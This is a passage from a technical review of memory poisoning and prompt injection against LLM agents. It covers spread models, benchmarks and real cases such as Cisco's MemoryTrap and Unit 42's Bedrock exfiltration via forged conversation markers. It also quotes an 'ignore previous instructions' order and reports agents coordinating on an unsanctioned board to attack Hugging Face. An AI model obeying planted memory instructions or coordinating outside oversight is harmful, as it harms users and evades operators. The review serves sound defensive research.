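As an illustration, 20 related requests, a 30% chance of retrieval, and a 50% chance each of acting and writing back give $r$ = 20 × 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 1.5. One contaminated session leads to 1.5 others on average, those lead to 2.25, and the tenth generation contains about 58. If a check on new entries halves $w$, $r$ falls to 0.75 and the contamination dies out after an average of 1/(1 − 0.75) = 4 sessions, including the first. Halving any other factor would have the same effect, so even an imperfect defence can stop the spread if it brings $r$ below 1.

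The formula works best early on. Once a store holds many contaminated entries, one session may retrieve several of them, and growth slows.

Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, take a fuller model from epidemiology. An affected session passes its content on at rate $\lambda$ until it corrects itself or somebody isolates it, which happens at rate $\gamma$. If recipients adopt the content with probability $q$, the reproduction number is

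$$\mathcal{R}_0 = \frac{\lambda}{\gamma}\,q$$

For a system that mixes several models, they replace this product with a matrix $K$. Its entry $K_{ba}$ is the average number of affected sessions of model $b$ that one affected session of model $a$ produces, and $\mathcal{R}_0$ is the size of the matrix's largest eigenvalue. $\mathcal{R}_0$ is at least as large as every diagonal entry. So if an affected session of one model produces, on average, more than one affected session of the same model, adding more resistant models elsewhere won't bring $\mathcal{R}_0$ below 1.

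The model also covers outbreaks that start without an attacker. If each of $M$ independent decisions has a small probability $p$ of going wrong without an attack, the probability of at least one error is $1-(1-p)^M$. With an illustrative $p$ of 1 in 10,000 and 20,000 decisions, that is 86%, so a large service should expect such an error and plan to contain it.

### One transcript for many users

Content spreads most easily when everyone shares one conversation. Yang and colleagues took their Slack setting from *MURMUR* by Patlan, Sheng and colleagues (2025), a framework for studying attacks. Its simulated users work in groups. Each group has its own task and sees only its own messages, but the agent reads the whole transcript. The attacker is an ordinary user who posts a message that sounds like team policy, such as a request to include a certain link in all reminders. The attack succeeds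 if the agent carries out the attacker's actions while serving another user.

The researchers adapted 111 tasks and 14 attacks from existing benchmarks for an airline, an office workspace and Slack. The table shows attack success rates when each session contains one attack and one honest task. It also compares the attack on Slack with standard prompt injection, where the hostile text arrives in a tool result.

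| Model | Attack by a user, all settings | With an input filter | Attack by a user, Slack | Prompt injection, Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 69.4% | 43.3% | 82% | 1.9% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 51.0% | 30.7% | 46% | 3.8% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 18.8% | 6.8% | 3% | 1.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 84.9% | 56.3% | 98% | 1.0% |

These models had largely learned to ignore the standard injections. A message from a colleague is harder to ignore because the agent is supposed to follow users' instructions, and the models distinguish the system, user and assistant roles much better than they distinguish one user from another. A filter that flagged every instruction would make the agent useless to the team.

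When the researchers ran one attack alongside five honest tasks, it compromised at least one task in about 59% of Slack sessions, 61% of airline sessions and 86% of workspace sessions. In most of those sessions, it compromised four or five. This doesn't prove that a write-back loop was at work, because the attacker's message stays in the transcript and all five tasks may have picked up the instruction directly from it. The agent's own compliant replies also stay there and may reinforce the instruction, but the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

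Patlan and colleagues reduced the attack success rate to 0% in all three settings by dividing the transcript. GPT-4o mini assigned each user to a task group, and the agent could read only that group's history. With GPT-4.1, the share of honest tasks completed fell from 81.3% to 66.7% on Slack and from 46.7% to 44.1% in the airline setting, partly because the grouping sometimes cut users off from context they needed. The share rose from 72.0% to 75.1% in the workspace setting. The defence can't help against an attacker in the same group as the victim.

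Patlan and colleagues also attacked two existing agents on their own Discord server. Continua, an assistant for group chats, put the attacker's link in another user's reminder, and ElizaOS transferred cryptocurrency to another user's account.

### A team's record of its successes

A transcript at least shows who wrote each message, but when a team of agents stores records of its successful jobs for reuse, one member's false statement can gain credibility from the team's correct result. *When Successful Collaboration Becomes an Attack Surface* (Ahn and Chang, 2026) tested this with three agents that debate a multiple-choice question for two rounds and then vote.

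In the simpler of the two memory designs, the program stores a debate only if the team's answer matches the answer key. Before each new question, it shows all three agents the three most similar stored debates. One agent is a malicious insider with no direct access to memory. This agent helps the team answer an early question correctly but adds a false claim about a later question. The answer passes the check, so the program stores the whole debate, including the false claim.

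Each run had ten earlier questions followed by the target question, and the insider could use up to three of the earlier ones. Ahn and Chang used 100 target questions from each of three sets: MMLU-Pro, which requires a lot of reasoning, TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions, and the medical exam MedMCQA. The table gives results for GPT-5.4 nano. The rate covers only questions the team answered correctly without an attack, and is the share of those on which the team switched to the insider's chosen wrong answer.

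| Memory and question set | False claim in the debate only | Poisoned record only | Both | Both, with an auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, MMLU-Pro | 3.6% | 22.9% | 32.5% | 15.7% |
| Simple, TruthfulQA | 18.1% | 60.2% | 79.5% | 45.8% |
| Simple, MedMCQA | 11.9% | 49.3% | 79.1% | 67.2% |
| G-Memory, MMLU-Pro | 2.5% | 9.9% | 22.2% | 7.4% |
| G-Memory, TruthfulQA | 25.3% | 13.9% | 34.2% | 17.7% |
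| G-Memory, MedMCQA | 10.5% | 18.4% | 39.5% | 27.6% |

With simple memory, the record misled the team three to six times as often as the same claim made in person, even though the insider was absent when the team read it. The honest agents tended to refute a colleague but defer to what looked like the team's own experience. On one medical question, an agent acknowledged the evidence for the right drug, then chose the wrong one because it followed the stored guidance. Gemma 4-31B showed the same overall trend. After reading a poisoned record, its honest agents gave the wrong answer a probability of 0.61 before the insider spoke in the new debate.

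G-Memory, an existing system that selects and organises past work, weakened the attack mainly at retrieval. With G-Memory, a poisoned record reached the team in 51% to 58% of cases, compared with 87% to 100% with simple memory. The high figures are partly due to the very small store. If it holds ten debates and three are poisoned, even a random draw of three will include a poisoned one 71% of the time. The insider also knew the question in advance, which few real insiders would.

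The auditor was a separate model that reviewed the debates afterwards. On MMLU-Pro, where false guidance can visibly conflict with the agents' own reasoning, the auditor cut the attack's success by about half with simple memory and by two thirds with G-Memory. It helped much less on MedMCQA, because a transcript contains little evidence about whether a specialised medical claim is true.

The experiment stops at the target question, so it doesn't test whether the team's wrong answer would enter memory and affect later questions. The simple design would have prevented this anyway, because the program doesn't store a debate whose answer fails the check against the key. A real service rarely has an answer key. If it treats a completed payment or a satisfied user as success, it may store the mistaken job and carry the error into later tasks. G-Memory stores failed tasks as well as successful ones,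 so its records depend on the system labelling the failures correctly.

### Private assistants that exchange files

Giving each user a private assistant doesn't fully stop poisoned context from spreading, because people still send each other documents. *SHARE-BORNE AI VIRUS* (2026) studies assistants that have separate memories and workspaces and can't message each other. One assistant reads a poisoned report and stores a false goal, such as promoting a brand or repeatedly running certain software. Later its user asks for a handover document, and the assistant puts the goal into that file. A colleague's assistant then reads the file and stores the goal too.

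The researchers simulated 36 groups of 3 to 12 people in workplaces and private life, with one poisoned file in each group. They ran every group twice per model, and all the assistants in a group used the same model. The second column of the table gives the share of assistants that stored the goal. The next two give the share of runs in which the chain reached a second or fourth assistant. The last column shows how often a clean assistant adopted the goal after reading a contaminated file.

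| Model | Assistants that stored the goal | Reached a second | Reached a fourth | Adopted after reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 38% | 57% | 24% | 69% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 47% | 67% | 44% | 76% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85% | 92% | 61% | 94% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 98% | 93% | 76% | 100% |

With DeepSeek V4-Pro, nearly all chains of contamination continued until the simulation ended or no one was left to contaminate. GPT-5.6 Luna's chains often stopped earlier, and about half of the remaining chains stopped with every two additional assistants.

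In larger simulations with 30 people and three poisoned files, the goal spread to 60% to 80% of assistants running GPT-5.6 Luna and 90% to 100% of those running GPT-OSS-120B or DeepSeek V4-Pro. Assistants contaminated early each passed the goal to an average of 1.3 to 2.1 others, a measured counterpart of $r$. This average fell below 1 as clean assistants ran out.

Clean assistants' limited exposure to the goal slowed its spread more than their resistance did. Only 18% to 55% of the files they read carried the goal, depending on the model, partly because contaminated assistants often left it out of what they wrote. In the larger simulations, 53% of contaminated assistants did not pass the goal on, while the most prolific 20% caused 69% of transmissions. One file written by a DeepSeek V4-Pro assistant kept contaminating new readers for 41 time steps and accounted, directly or through later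 files, for 22 of the 30 cases in its run. Clearing an assistant's memory would not have ended that outbreak, because the file could contaminate the assistant again.

These rates come from conditions that favour the attacker. The main attack needed the assistants to contact the attacker's server, which OpenClaw, the software that ran the assistants, allows by default. When the assistants had to carry the content from memory alone, it degraded with each step. The researchers also tuned the attack separately for each model until it reached a second assistant in development tests. This tuning took 4,002 trial jobs for GPT-5.6 Luna. For Grok 4.6, they stopped after 571 because of the cost, when about a fifth of the chains reached a second assistant.

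An operator can block this version of the attack by restricting which outside servers an assistant may contact. The researchers also tried an existing classifier that checks whether an instruction in a new memory seems to come from someone other than the user. It caught every contaminated memory from the main attack and wrongly flagged 4 of 24 harmless memories that resembled instructions. This is limited evidence that the classifier is reliable, because the test used one fixed attack, and an attacker who knew about the classifier might be able to word the content to avoid detection.

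### Half-finished work

Agents also hand unfinished tasks to each other, and the earlier trading experiments showed that a model can inherit another model's drift this way. Wu and colleagues tested whether an agent would complete a harmful action that another agent had prepared. In each of 20 scenarios, including software releases and financial work, a version of Qwen-27B with weakened safeguards received a harmful request, inspected the situation and proposed the harmful step. A second agent then received this history and was told to continue. It could carry out the step or finish the task safely with another tool.

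The four model services in the main comparison caused harm in 0% to 5% of ordinary tasks but in 40% to 95% of tasks with an inherited history. The harm rate was 5 to 45 percentage points higher with the inherited history than with a direct request for the same harmful action. Each service attempted each scenario once per condition, so a 5-point difference is a single scenario.

An agent that almost never starts a harmful course of action may therefore still continue one. In the epidemic model, first errors can be rare while $q$ is high. But the experiment covers only one handover, with a history written to be harmful, so it can't establish $\mathcal{R}_0$ or show that a chain would continue. The harmless outcomes include timeouts and failed attempts as well as refusals, so they don't all count as resistance.

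### Runs that were meant to be separate

In one real case, agents built a shared channel themselves, and no outside poisoner was involved. Wijk and Cotra of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its agents came to attack the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026 (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). Greenblatt's summary of the same title (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used an unsanctioned message board between 7 and 13 July. Wu and colleagues cite the investigation's figures of more than 70,000 messages and files on the board and about 700 agents that joined the attack. The case shows that agents in separate sandboxes can still share state, and that they will use a shared channel to coordinate on a large scale. It doesn't show how many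 agents joined because of what they read, since agents with similar tasks may arrive at the same idea independently, and about 500 agents used the board without joining. It is also weak evidence of how fast a planted record would spread among the customers of an ordinary service.

How the agents first found the board is unclear. Wu and colleagues suggest that an unnoticed connection between runs, common inputs or independent discovery could explain it. They had no access to OpenAI's systems, so they looked for unnoticed connections between runs in 14 publicly documented setups for testing agents. With mini-SWE-agent, a coding agent, two supposedly separate containers joined the same default network, and one could read a file served by the other once it had the address. Harbor, another test system, gave each project its own network, and the same kind of read failed. Switching off the receiving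 container's network in mini-SWE-agent also blocked the read while still letting the agent run commands locally.

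## How often attacks work in realistic tests and deployed products

Tests meant to show that an attack is possible usually favor the attacker, most often by giving the agent an almost empty memory. MINJA's agents began with four records or none, so few other records competed with the attacker's.

In some tests, including Ahn and Chang's test with a malicious insider, the attacker also knows what the victim will ask, which an outsider would have to guess.

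Many test systems also lack deduplication, the step that drops or merges repeated entries. Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026), in *When Agents Remember Too Much*, point out that an attack called Zombie Agents works only if the agent stores the same text hundreds of times, so simple deduplication would stop it.

Another common weakness is the use of old models, since developers have trained newer ones to ignore many hostile instructions. But a newer model isn't always harder to fool. In tests by Pulipaka and colleagues, GPT-5.5 stored almost every false preference.

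### Six honest records

In *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026), Sunil, Sinha and colleagues repeated the MINJA attack on a health-record agent whose memory all hospital staff share. The attacker claimed, in 50 different wordings, that one patient's data had moved to another patient's file. A staff member then asked how long the first patient's last stay in intensive care had been. To answer, the agent fetched the stored records with the smallest edit distance from the question, which are those that need the fewest single-character changes to match it.

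The researchers ran the attack against an empty memory and against one that already held six legitimate records, two about the same patient and four general health queries. The table shows how often the agent answered with the wrong patient's data.

| Memory before the attack | Records fetched | GPT-4o-mini | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 3 | 62% | 52.9% |
| Six honest records | 3 | 6.7% | 0% |
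| Six honest records | 5 | 20% | 13.3% |
| Six honest records | 10 | 38% | 27.3% |

With GPT-4o-mini, the honest records mostly ranked above the poisoned ones. In the last row, though, the attacker had planted four records, so retrieving ten records returned the entire store. The attack still succeeded less often than it did against an empty memory, probably because the model also had correct examples to follow.

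This is a small experiment, with one pair of patients, one question and two old models. Some of the percentages can't come from 50 trials (6.67% of 50 is 3.3), so the number of runs behind each figure is unclear. The attack was also weaker than the original. In Sunil and colleagues' example, even the shortened claim named both patients, which made the stored record less similar to a plain question. Dong and colleagues shortened their queries fully, and on two data sets their attack still worked well after benign records were added.

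How hard a store is to poison this way depends more on the number of legitimate records that could be retrieved for the same question than on the store's total size. Even a real hospital system with millions of records may contain nothing about a patient who arrived yesterday. Sunil and colleagues go further than their data when they argue that such a system would be very hard to poison.

### Five memory systems

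Three larger benchmarks from 2026 use newer models, but each defines "attack success rate" differently, so their headline figures are not comparable. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) counts an attack as successful if the agent obeys the hostile text in the session where it reads it. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) counts an attempt as successful if the agent stores the text. *After the Attacker Leaves* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) counts an attack that passes through storage as successful if it causes harm in at least one of five later sessions.

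None of the three benchmarks measures whether poisoned content passes from one user to another. Dash and colleagues explicitly exclude memory stores that several users share, and the other two benchmarks test a single assistant across sessions.

MemoryDojo joins existing test tasks in office work, travel, banking and Slack into sequences of 3 to 60 sessions. Each session starts with a fresh context window, to which the memory system adds whatever it retrieves. In the main tests, the only attack is one piece of hostile text that the researchers append to a tool result in the first session. For example, an email might falsely say that the user prefers to have all invoices forwarded to a certain address.

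The researchers compared five memory systems, with GPT-5.6 Luna as the agent. They also tried a version of the hostile text that GPT-5.6 Sol had rewritten for each system over several rounds of trial runs. In another experiment, the memory already held about 50 harmless conversations. A task counts as affected if the agent does what the attacker wants, and a sequence counts as affected if at least one later task is.

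| Memory system | Tasks that retrieved plain text | Tasks affected, plain text | Tasks affected, tuned text | Sequences affected, tuned text | Tasks affected, long history | Sequences affected, long history |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM (linked notes) | 89.8% | 21.0% | 44.0% | 71.0% | 4.7% | 31.5% |
| Graphiti (graph of relations) | 33.4% | 7.8% | 9.3% | 30.1% | 1.5% | 12.9% |
| Letta (layered memory) | 64.9% | 15.3% | 46.3% | 50.5% | 0% | 0% |
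| Mem0 (extracted facts) | 56.7% | 7.9% | 21.0% | 39.8% | 2.6% | 21.8% |
| Memora (facts linked to past sessions) | 86.2% | 20.4% | 29.8% | 66.7% | 5.3% | 45.2% |

The sequences with a long history also mixed all four kinds of work, so the history alone doesn't explain the whole drop. But every system was less affected in these sequences than in mixed sequences without the history. Even when an attack affects a small share of tasks, a user who runs many tasks can still encounter it. With Memora, the attack affected about one task in 19 but reached nearly half of the sequences.

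Storage alone is a weak indicator of the danger. Four of the five systems stored at least a fragment of the plain text in about 98% of runs or more, but they differed widely in how often they retrieved it. Graphiti keeps whole sessions but returns only short facts about how things are related. In one banking run, the stored session contained the exact hostile text, but the returned facts left it out. In *MemPoison*, Gao tested ten agents and similarly found that stores that kept text as intact records were the most vulnerable, while those that broke it into facts were comparatively robust.

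Letta behaved differently from the others because it supplies its core memory in every session. With the tuned text, the share of affected tasks (46.3%) was close to the share of affected sequences (50.5%), which suggests that once the poison affected one task in a sequence, it affected nearly all the later ones. But after a long harmless history, the poison mostly failed to persist, and the attack never succeeded.

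A test that stopped after the first session would have rated the tuned text as the weaker attack. On Graphiti, the agent immediately obeyed the plain text in 23.1% of runs and the tuned text in only 4.3%, but the tuned text affected more of the later tasks. The same reversal occurred on A-MEM and Mem0.

MemoryDojo also provides some evidence of the write-back loop. Depending on the system, 37% to 63% of retrievals of the tuned poison included an entry that the agent had written or altered in a later session. With the plain text, the range was 18% to 40%.

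In the sequences with a long history, poisoning barely changed the share of tasks that the agents completed, so their ordinary work gave little sign of an attack. But poisoning made agents with A-MEM, Graphiti and Mem0 worse at answering questions about the earlier conversations.

### Files that the agent always reads

Xu and colleagues tested simpler forms of storage in Nanobot, a small open-source assistant. Nanobot inserts a memory file into the system prompt at every turn, with an instruction to apply saved preferences without asking for confirmation. It also keeps a file of standing tasks, which the agent carries out every 30 minutes on a timer, even when the user is away. An attacker might send an email asking the agent to add a "weekly tracking" task that sends the user's private files to an outside server.

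The benchmark has 30 attacks on the task file and 36 on the memory file. After each attempt to plant the text, the researchers started five new sessions. The table shows the share of all attempts that planted the text and the share that caused harm in the first and fifth of those sessions.

| Model | Task file: planted | Harm, session 1 | Harm, session 5 | Memory file: planted | Harm, session 1 | Harm, session 5 |
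|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 93.3% | 76.7% | 70.0% | 66.7% | 44.4% | 41.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 60.0% | 56.7% | 50.0% | 47.2% | 30.6% | 36.1% |
| GLM-5 | 40.0% | 36.7% | 33.3% | 25.0% | 11.1% | 11.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10.0% | 10.0% | 10.0% | 22.2% | 16.7% | 16.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.3% | 3.3% | 3.3% | 8.3% | 8.3% | 8.3% |

Xu and colleagues conclude that planted text does not fade, but the design of their memory-file test made that result likely, because the file stayed the same and the agent did no other work between the five sessions. They also repeated the same on-topic request in every session, and they describe the resulting trigger rates as an upper bound. In MemoryDojo, where the agent did real tasks in between, the attack weakened over time on every system except Letta. Planted text therefore seems to last longest in memory that the agent reads every time.

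GPT-5.4's 3.3% is one attack out of 30, and its 8.3% is three out of 36. Those four cases are too few to conclude that GPT-5.4 always acts on planted text.

For all five models, attacks through the memory file succeeded less often than attacks that took effect immediately. Li and colleagues found the opposite for planted instructions, so the effect of delay evidently depends on the agent and the wording of the attack.

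The attacks again had a modest effect on normal work. Under attack, GPT-5.4's score on the users' own tasks fell from 97.2% to 91.4%, and Qwen's fell from 92.4% to 91.6%. There were only 12 of these tasks, so even GPT-5.4's drop could be due to chance.

Dash and colleagues tested two more widely known agents, OpenClaw and Hermes, on 3,240 attack cases. Both agents ran the model GPT-OSS-120B. OpenClaw stored the hostile content in 34.3% of attempts on average, and Hermes in 66.7%. Once the content was in memory, a related request in a new session triggered it 17.4% of the time on OpenClaw and 64.7% on Hermes. Multiplying the two rates for each type of attack and averaging the results gives an overall success rate of about 5% for OpenClaw and 43% for Hermes.

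The researchers attribute the gap to design. Hermes saves more freely and loads its memory into every session, whereas OpenClaw has to call a search tool to retrieve anything. Nanobot fits this explanation. It also loads its memory automatically, and the first related request triggered the planted text in 44% to 100% of cases, depending on the model. That is the same measure as the 17.4% and 64.7% above. (For some kinds of task, Dash and colleagues pasted the hostile text into the prompt as labelled outside data, so the storage rates may differ when an agent fetches the text itself.)

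Hermes looks better in the benchmark by Xu and colleagues. Moving the memory-file attacks from Nanobot to Hermes reduced their success rate from 52.8% to 27.8% with Qwen and from 22.2% to 5.6% with Claude Sonnet 4.6. They attribute the drop to the models, which more often recognised the hostile text as untrusted in Hermes. An agent's security rating is therefore hard to interpret unless it names the model used.

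### What prompt injection defences catch

Dash and colleagues tested whether four existing filters against prompt injection also block memory poisoning. They separated obvious attacks, which use explicit commands or conspicuous repetition, from disguised ones, which look like ordinary facts, records of past jobs or work procedures. An obvious attack might be an instruction to remember that the user prefers to skip two-factor authentication. A disguised one might be a line in a network guide saying that staff normally re-enter their passwords at a certain address.

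| Filter | Obvious attacks caught | Disguised attacks caught | Harmless text flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| PromptArmor | 84.4% | 42.5% | 1.0% |
| CommandSans | 68.3% | 28.3% | 45.0% |
| PIGuard | 51.7% | 18.3% | 0.3% |
| DataFilter | 28.9% | 10.7% | 53.3% |

PromptArmor, which uses a large language model as its guard, catches the most attacks of both kinds and flags very little harmless text, but it still misses more than half of the disguised attacks. Retraining PIGuard on memory attacks raised its detection of disguised attacks to 46.7%, but it then flagged 5.3% of harmless text. Adapting PromptArmor didn't help.

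The harm from these misses depends on the agent. On OpenClaw, false facts and invented records changed later behaviour in less than 4% of attempts, so little harm results when a filter misses them. On Hermes, the disguised attacks succeeded in 26% to 36% of attempts.

Xu and colleagues tried defences that change the text the agent reads instead of filtering it. Marking both files as untrusted cut the share of attacks that caused later harm from 66.7% to 48.5% for Qwen, from 24.2% to 12.1% for GLM-5 and from 16.7% to 3.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Nearly all of the improvement came from agents writing less of the hostile text to the files. Once the text was in a file, they usually acted on it as often as before.

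A general warning in the system prompt stopped every attack on Claude, but Claude's score on ordinary tasks fell from 87.9% to 78.6%. With Qwen, memory-file attacks succeeded more often with the warning (72.2%) than without it (52.8%). The researchers also told the agents that they could edit both files and challenge suspicious entries, but the agents didn't remove or correct any.

### Recommendations planted for profit

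The best evidence of memory poisoning outside the laboratory concerns advertising. Microsoft (2026) found companies that had hidden instructions behind "Summarize with AI" buttons on their websites. Clicking one opens the user's assistant with a prefilled prompt to summarize the page and remember the company as a trusted source. Some prompts also included complete marketing copy for the assistant to remember. These instructions may be hard for an assistant to distinguish from real preferences because they arrive in the user's own message.

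Microsoft's researchers reviewed AI-related links in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 different prompts of this kind from 31 companies. All were real businesses, not criminal groups, and they included health and finance companies and a security vendor. Free tools supply ready-made code for the buttons, and their makers advertise them as a way to get a brand into AI memory.

These attempts target each user's own assistant. The same button can poison the memories of many people's assistants, but each person has to click it, and nothing passes from one memory to another. Microsoft observed attempts but did not observe harm, and it doesn't report how many people clicked or how many memories assistants stored. It does report that success varied by product and over time. Its account of a finance chief who signs a multi-million contract on a poisoned recommendation is an imagined scenario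 with a fictitious vendor. The count of 31 companies is probably too low, because a survey of email links misses people who click such a button while browsing.

### Claude Code and Amazon Bedrock

Cisco demonstrated a more serious attack on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. A user asks the agent to set up a downloaded project, and the agent offers to install the software packages the project needs. If the user agrees, a script in one package runs during installation and overwrites the agent's memory files for every project. The script also changes a global setting so that attacker-controlled text enters the context before each prompt, and it turns automatic memory back on if the user has disabled it.

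Claude Code loaded the first 200 lines of these memory files into its system prompt. In the demonstration, the poisoned agent advised storing a secret access key directly in shared source code and gave no security warning. After Cisco reported the problem, Anthropic removed user memories from the system prompt in version 2.1.50. OWASP published an account of the attack, named MemoryTrap, by one of the Cisco researchers, and calls the change the right fix for the attack path they had found.

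Anthropic holds that Claude Code fully trusts the machine's user and any script running under that user's account, and that users must vet the packages they install. This is a fair point about how the attacker gets in, since a malicious script with those rights could have stolen the key directly. But poisoning the memory also lets the attacker keep influencing the user's work after the installation, through advice the user trusts.

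Cisco's MemoryTrap demonstration stayed on one user's machine, and nobody reported a real victim. *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users* (2026), a Help Net Security interview, introduces MemoryTrap as evidence that one poisoned memory can spread between users. In the interview, Cisco's Idan Habler says only that an infected memory "might" do so, and Cisco's post mentions the spread of insecure practices to teammates only as a risk.

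Unit 42's *When AI Remembers Too Much* (2025) describes the attack mentioned earlier on a travel-booking bot, which the researchers built on Amazon Bedrock. The victim gives the bot a link to a page about national parks that contains hidden text. When the session ends, Bedrock has a model summarise it for memory. The hidden text includes forged markers that appear to close the conversation, so the model treats what follows as part of its own instructions and copies it into the summary. In a later session, the bot silently sends the victim's conversation history to the attacker's server.

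The attack stayed in the memory of the user who submitted the link. The data theft worked, but only in a test with a fictional victim. Amazon replied that the prompt-attack policy in Bedrock's Guardrails protects effectively against such attacks, but Unit 42 had left Guardrails switched off, so the demonstration didn't test that claim. However, the hidden text contains explicit instructions, the kind that the filters in Dash and colleagues' tests caught most often.

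Unit 42 found that the default permissions created by a toolkit for a different Bedrock product, AgentCore, let one agent read the memories of every other agent in the same account. This could disclose more than one user's data, but reading the memories doesn't poison them.

### Whether attackers already use it

Some security specialists hold that attackers do not yet use memory poisoning widely. The cases above are consistent with that view if "attackers" means criminals. Cisco and Unit 42 attacked their own test set-ups, and Microsoft found only legitimate businesses poisoning memory. Patlan and colleagues made two existing agents act against other users, but on their own Discord server. The agents that attacked Hugging Face shared a message board, but no outsider had poisoned it.

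TrapDoor, a cryptocurrency-stealing campaign that spread through 34 software packages, may be an exception. Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues cite a report on it among recent warnings about memory risks. Criminal cases are also easy to miss, since the harm may occur weeks after the agent read the hostile text, in a session that looks normal.

The view is already out of date if "attackers" includes anyone who plants a memory without the user's informed consent. The 31 companies did so for ordinary commercial reasons and needed little skill. Their prompts use the same route a fraudster would need to make an assistant recommend a fake investment site.

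## Isolating sessions and tenants

Operators can limit who a planted memory reaches, even though they can't stop outsiders from trying to plant one. Session isolation keeps one session's context and memory out of other sessions unless a rule allows it, and tenant isolation does the same between customers or teams. Neither depends on recognising hostile text, so both work as well against a colleague's well-meant date filter as against an attacker's note.

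Isolation also slows the write-back loop. In the formula $r = n\,e\,q\,w$, it lowers $n$, the number of later related sessions that can reach a bad entry. The earlier illustration had 20 related requests and $r$ = 1.5. If ten tenants with separate stores each make two of those requests, $r$ falls to 0.15 in each store. If one large tenant makes 15 of them, $r$ within that tenant is still about 1.1. Isolation may also raise $e$, the chance of retrieving the entry, because a smaller store holds fewer legitimate records to compete with a poisoned one. In the tests by Sunil and colleagues, six legitimate records were enough to make a large difference.

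### A separate context for each session

The first layer gives every session its own context window and never puts two users' text into the same model call. According to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a shared window is risky because developers train most models on conversations with one user, which doesn't teach the models to track who may see what. The paper cites leakage rates of roughly 40% in summaries of multi-party meetings, even when the prompt contained explicit privacy instructions.

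A shared context window also lets one user give orders in another's name. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that combines a homeowner's request to read her guests' messages with a guest's order to ignore previous instructions and open the front door. The paper reports that the attack remained practical against SecAlign, a defence that trains a model to resist injected instructions, but gives no success rate.

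Their own system, SEAgent, keeps five things separate for each user: the context, the calls that agents make to tools and to each other, the responses, the memory, and a graph of which tools, databases and agents have passed information to which others. The context contains only text from that user's sessions. The model produces a user's calls and responses from that user's context and memory alone, and SEAgent builds the graph from the calls and the memory. Ji and colleagues conclude that nothing one user does can affect another, a property known as non-interference.

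The SEAgent paper argues for this property formally but doesn't test it. Its experiments report 0% attack success rates for other routes, such as hostile tool results. The argument also holds only if users share no tools or databases, since SEAgent doesn't give each user a separate copy. In the paper's smart-home example, a guest leaves a message with one tool and the owner's agent reads it with another, so the guest's words legitimately enter the owner's context. SEAgent has to handle that case with different rules, which block sensitive actions after an agent has read untrusted content.

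Nagaraja, Bagari and Bahsi (2026), in *When Prompts Control Robots*, compared shared and separate model calls. They used LLaMAR, a system that controls simulated household robots, with GPT-4o-mini as the model. Normally a single call receives every robot's observations and chooses every robot's next action. The researchers added a false notice to the observations of one robot, Alice, saying that a mug and an egg were contaminated and someone must break them. The other robot, Bob, had unaltered observations and was supposed to put food in the fridge.

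Giving each robot a separate call stopped the attack from spreading to Bob but did not protect against direct injection. Bob took part in the attack in 3 of 5 runs with shared calls and in 0 of 5 with separate calls. Alice could still read the notice and made an average of 4.4 harmful attempts per run, up from 0.8 with shared calls. The attack achieved 50% of its objectives, down from 90% with shared calls. When both robots' observations contained the notice, Bob followed it in every run under either design.

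With only five runs per condition, all three affected runs would fall in the shared group about one time in twelve even if separation made no difference. Bob was affected in all five runs of an earlier batch with the same shared design, which strengthens the case that separation helps but also shows how much results vary between such small batches.

The robots still shared a memory, and the researchers exploited it. They wrote a notice saying that the egg was leaking salmonella onto the bread and lettuce, so that breaking it would seem to protect the food Bob was moving. The claim appeared in the shared memory in all five runs and in Bob's written reasoning in four. Bob broke the egg in one run, after finishing its own task.

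Some services cache the model's intermediate results for text it has already processed and reuse them to save time. Lin and colleagues describe a study in which a model that reused such a cache sometimes made different decisions from one that read the same visible text afresh, because the cache carried information from its original context. An operator who reuses caches across tenants therefore can't rule out contamination by checking the visible text alone, though the study doesn't show a leak between tenants.

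### Dividing the memory store

In the notation $R(S, u, x)$, isolating the store means using $u$ to limit what a search can return. The MemLeak tests by Mudgal and colleagues showed that a system can do this by dividing the store before the search, filtering by owner during it, or checking who owns the results afterward. A partition doesn't help if the program opens the wrong one, and a developer can forget the owner filter in one of many queries. A check after the search keeps other users' records out of the context window, but those records can still take up places in the top $k$. If $k$ is 4 and another user's records take all four places, the current user gets no memories. An attacker could therefore suppress someone's useful memories without getting any text into their context.

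*AIM* (2026) proposes a memory framework that restricts access at the search index with a fixed rule instead of asking a model to decide. Other users can't retrieve a memory that the system has classified as private. But if the system mislabels a private fact as shared, everyone with access to the shared memory can retrieve it.

Agents can also read records without searching for them. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) describes tests on memclaw.net, a production memory service, in which an agent whose trust level was too low to read another group's records could still fetch one by its ID. The service identified the agent but didn't apply the trust rule to fetches by ID. Both groups belonged to the same tenant, so the test doesn't show a leak between customers, but a service that enforced tenant boundaries only in search would let one customer's agent fetch another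 customer's records in the same way.

*memorywire* (2026), a proposed common format for memory operations, guards against this kind of error by checking both the record's ID and the agent it belongs to when a reviewer approves, rejects or merges memories. But all reviewers use the same access token, so the system doesn't separate one operator from another.

A properly divided memory store blocks MINJA's basic route and prevents the exposure of other users' logins that So and colleagues measured. Telling a model to withhold what it has retrieved is a much weaker protection. *GateMem* (2026), a benchmark for agents whose memory serves several people, includes cases in which a system correctly took a restricted or redacted action but still revealed or confirmed the protected fact in its written reply.

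### Who names the tenant

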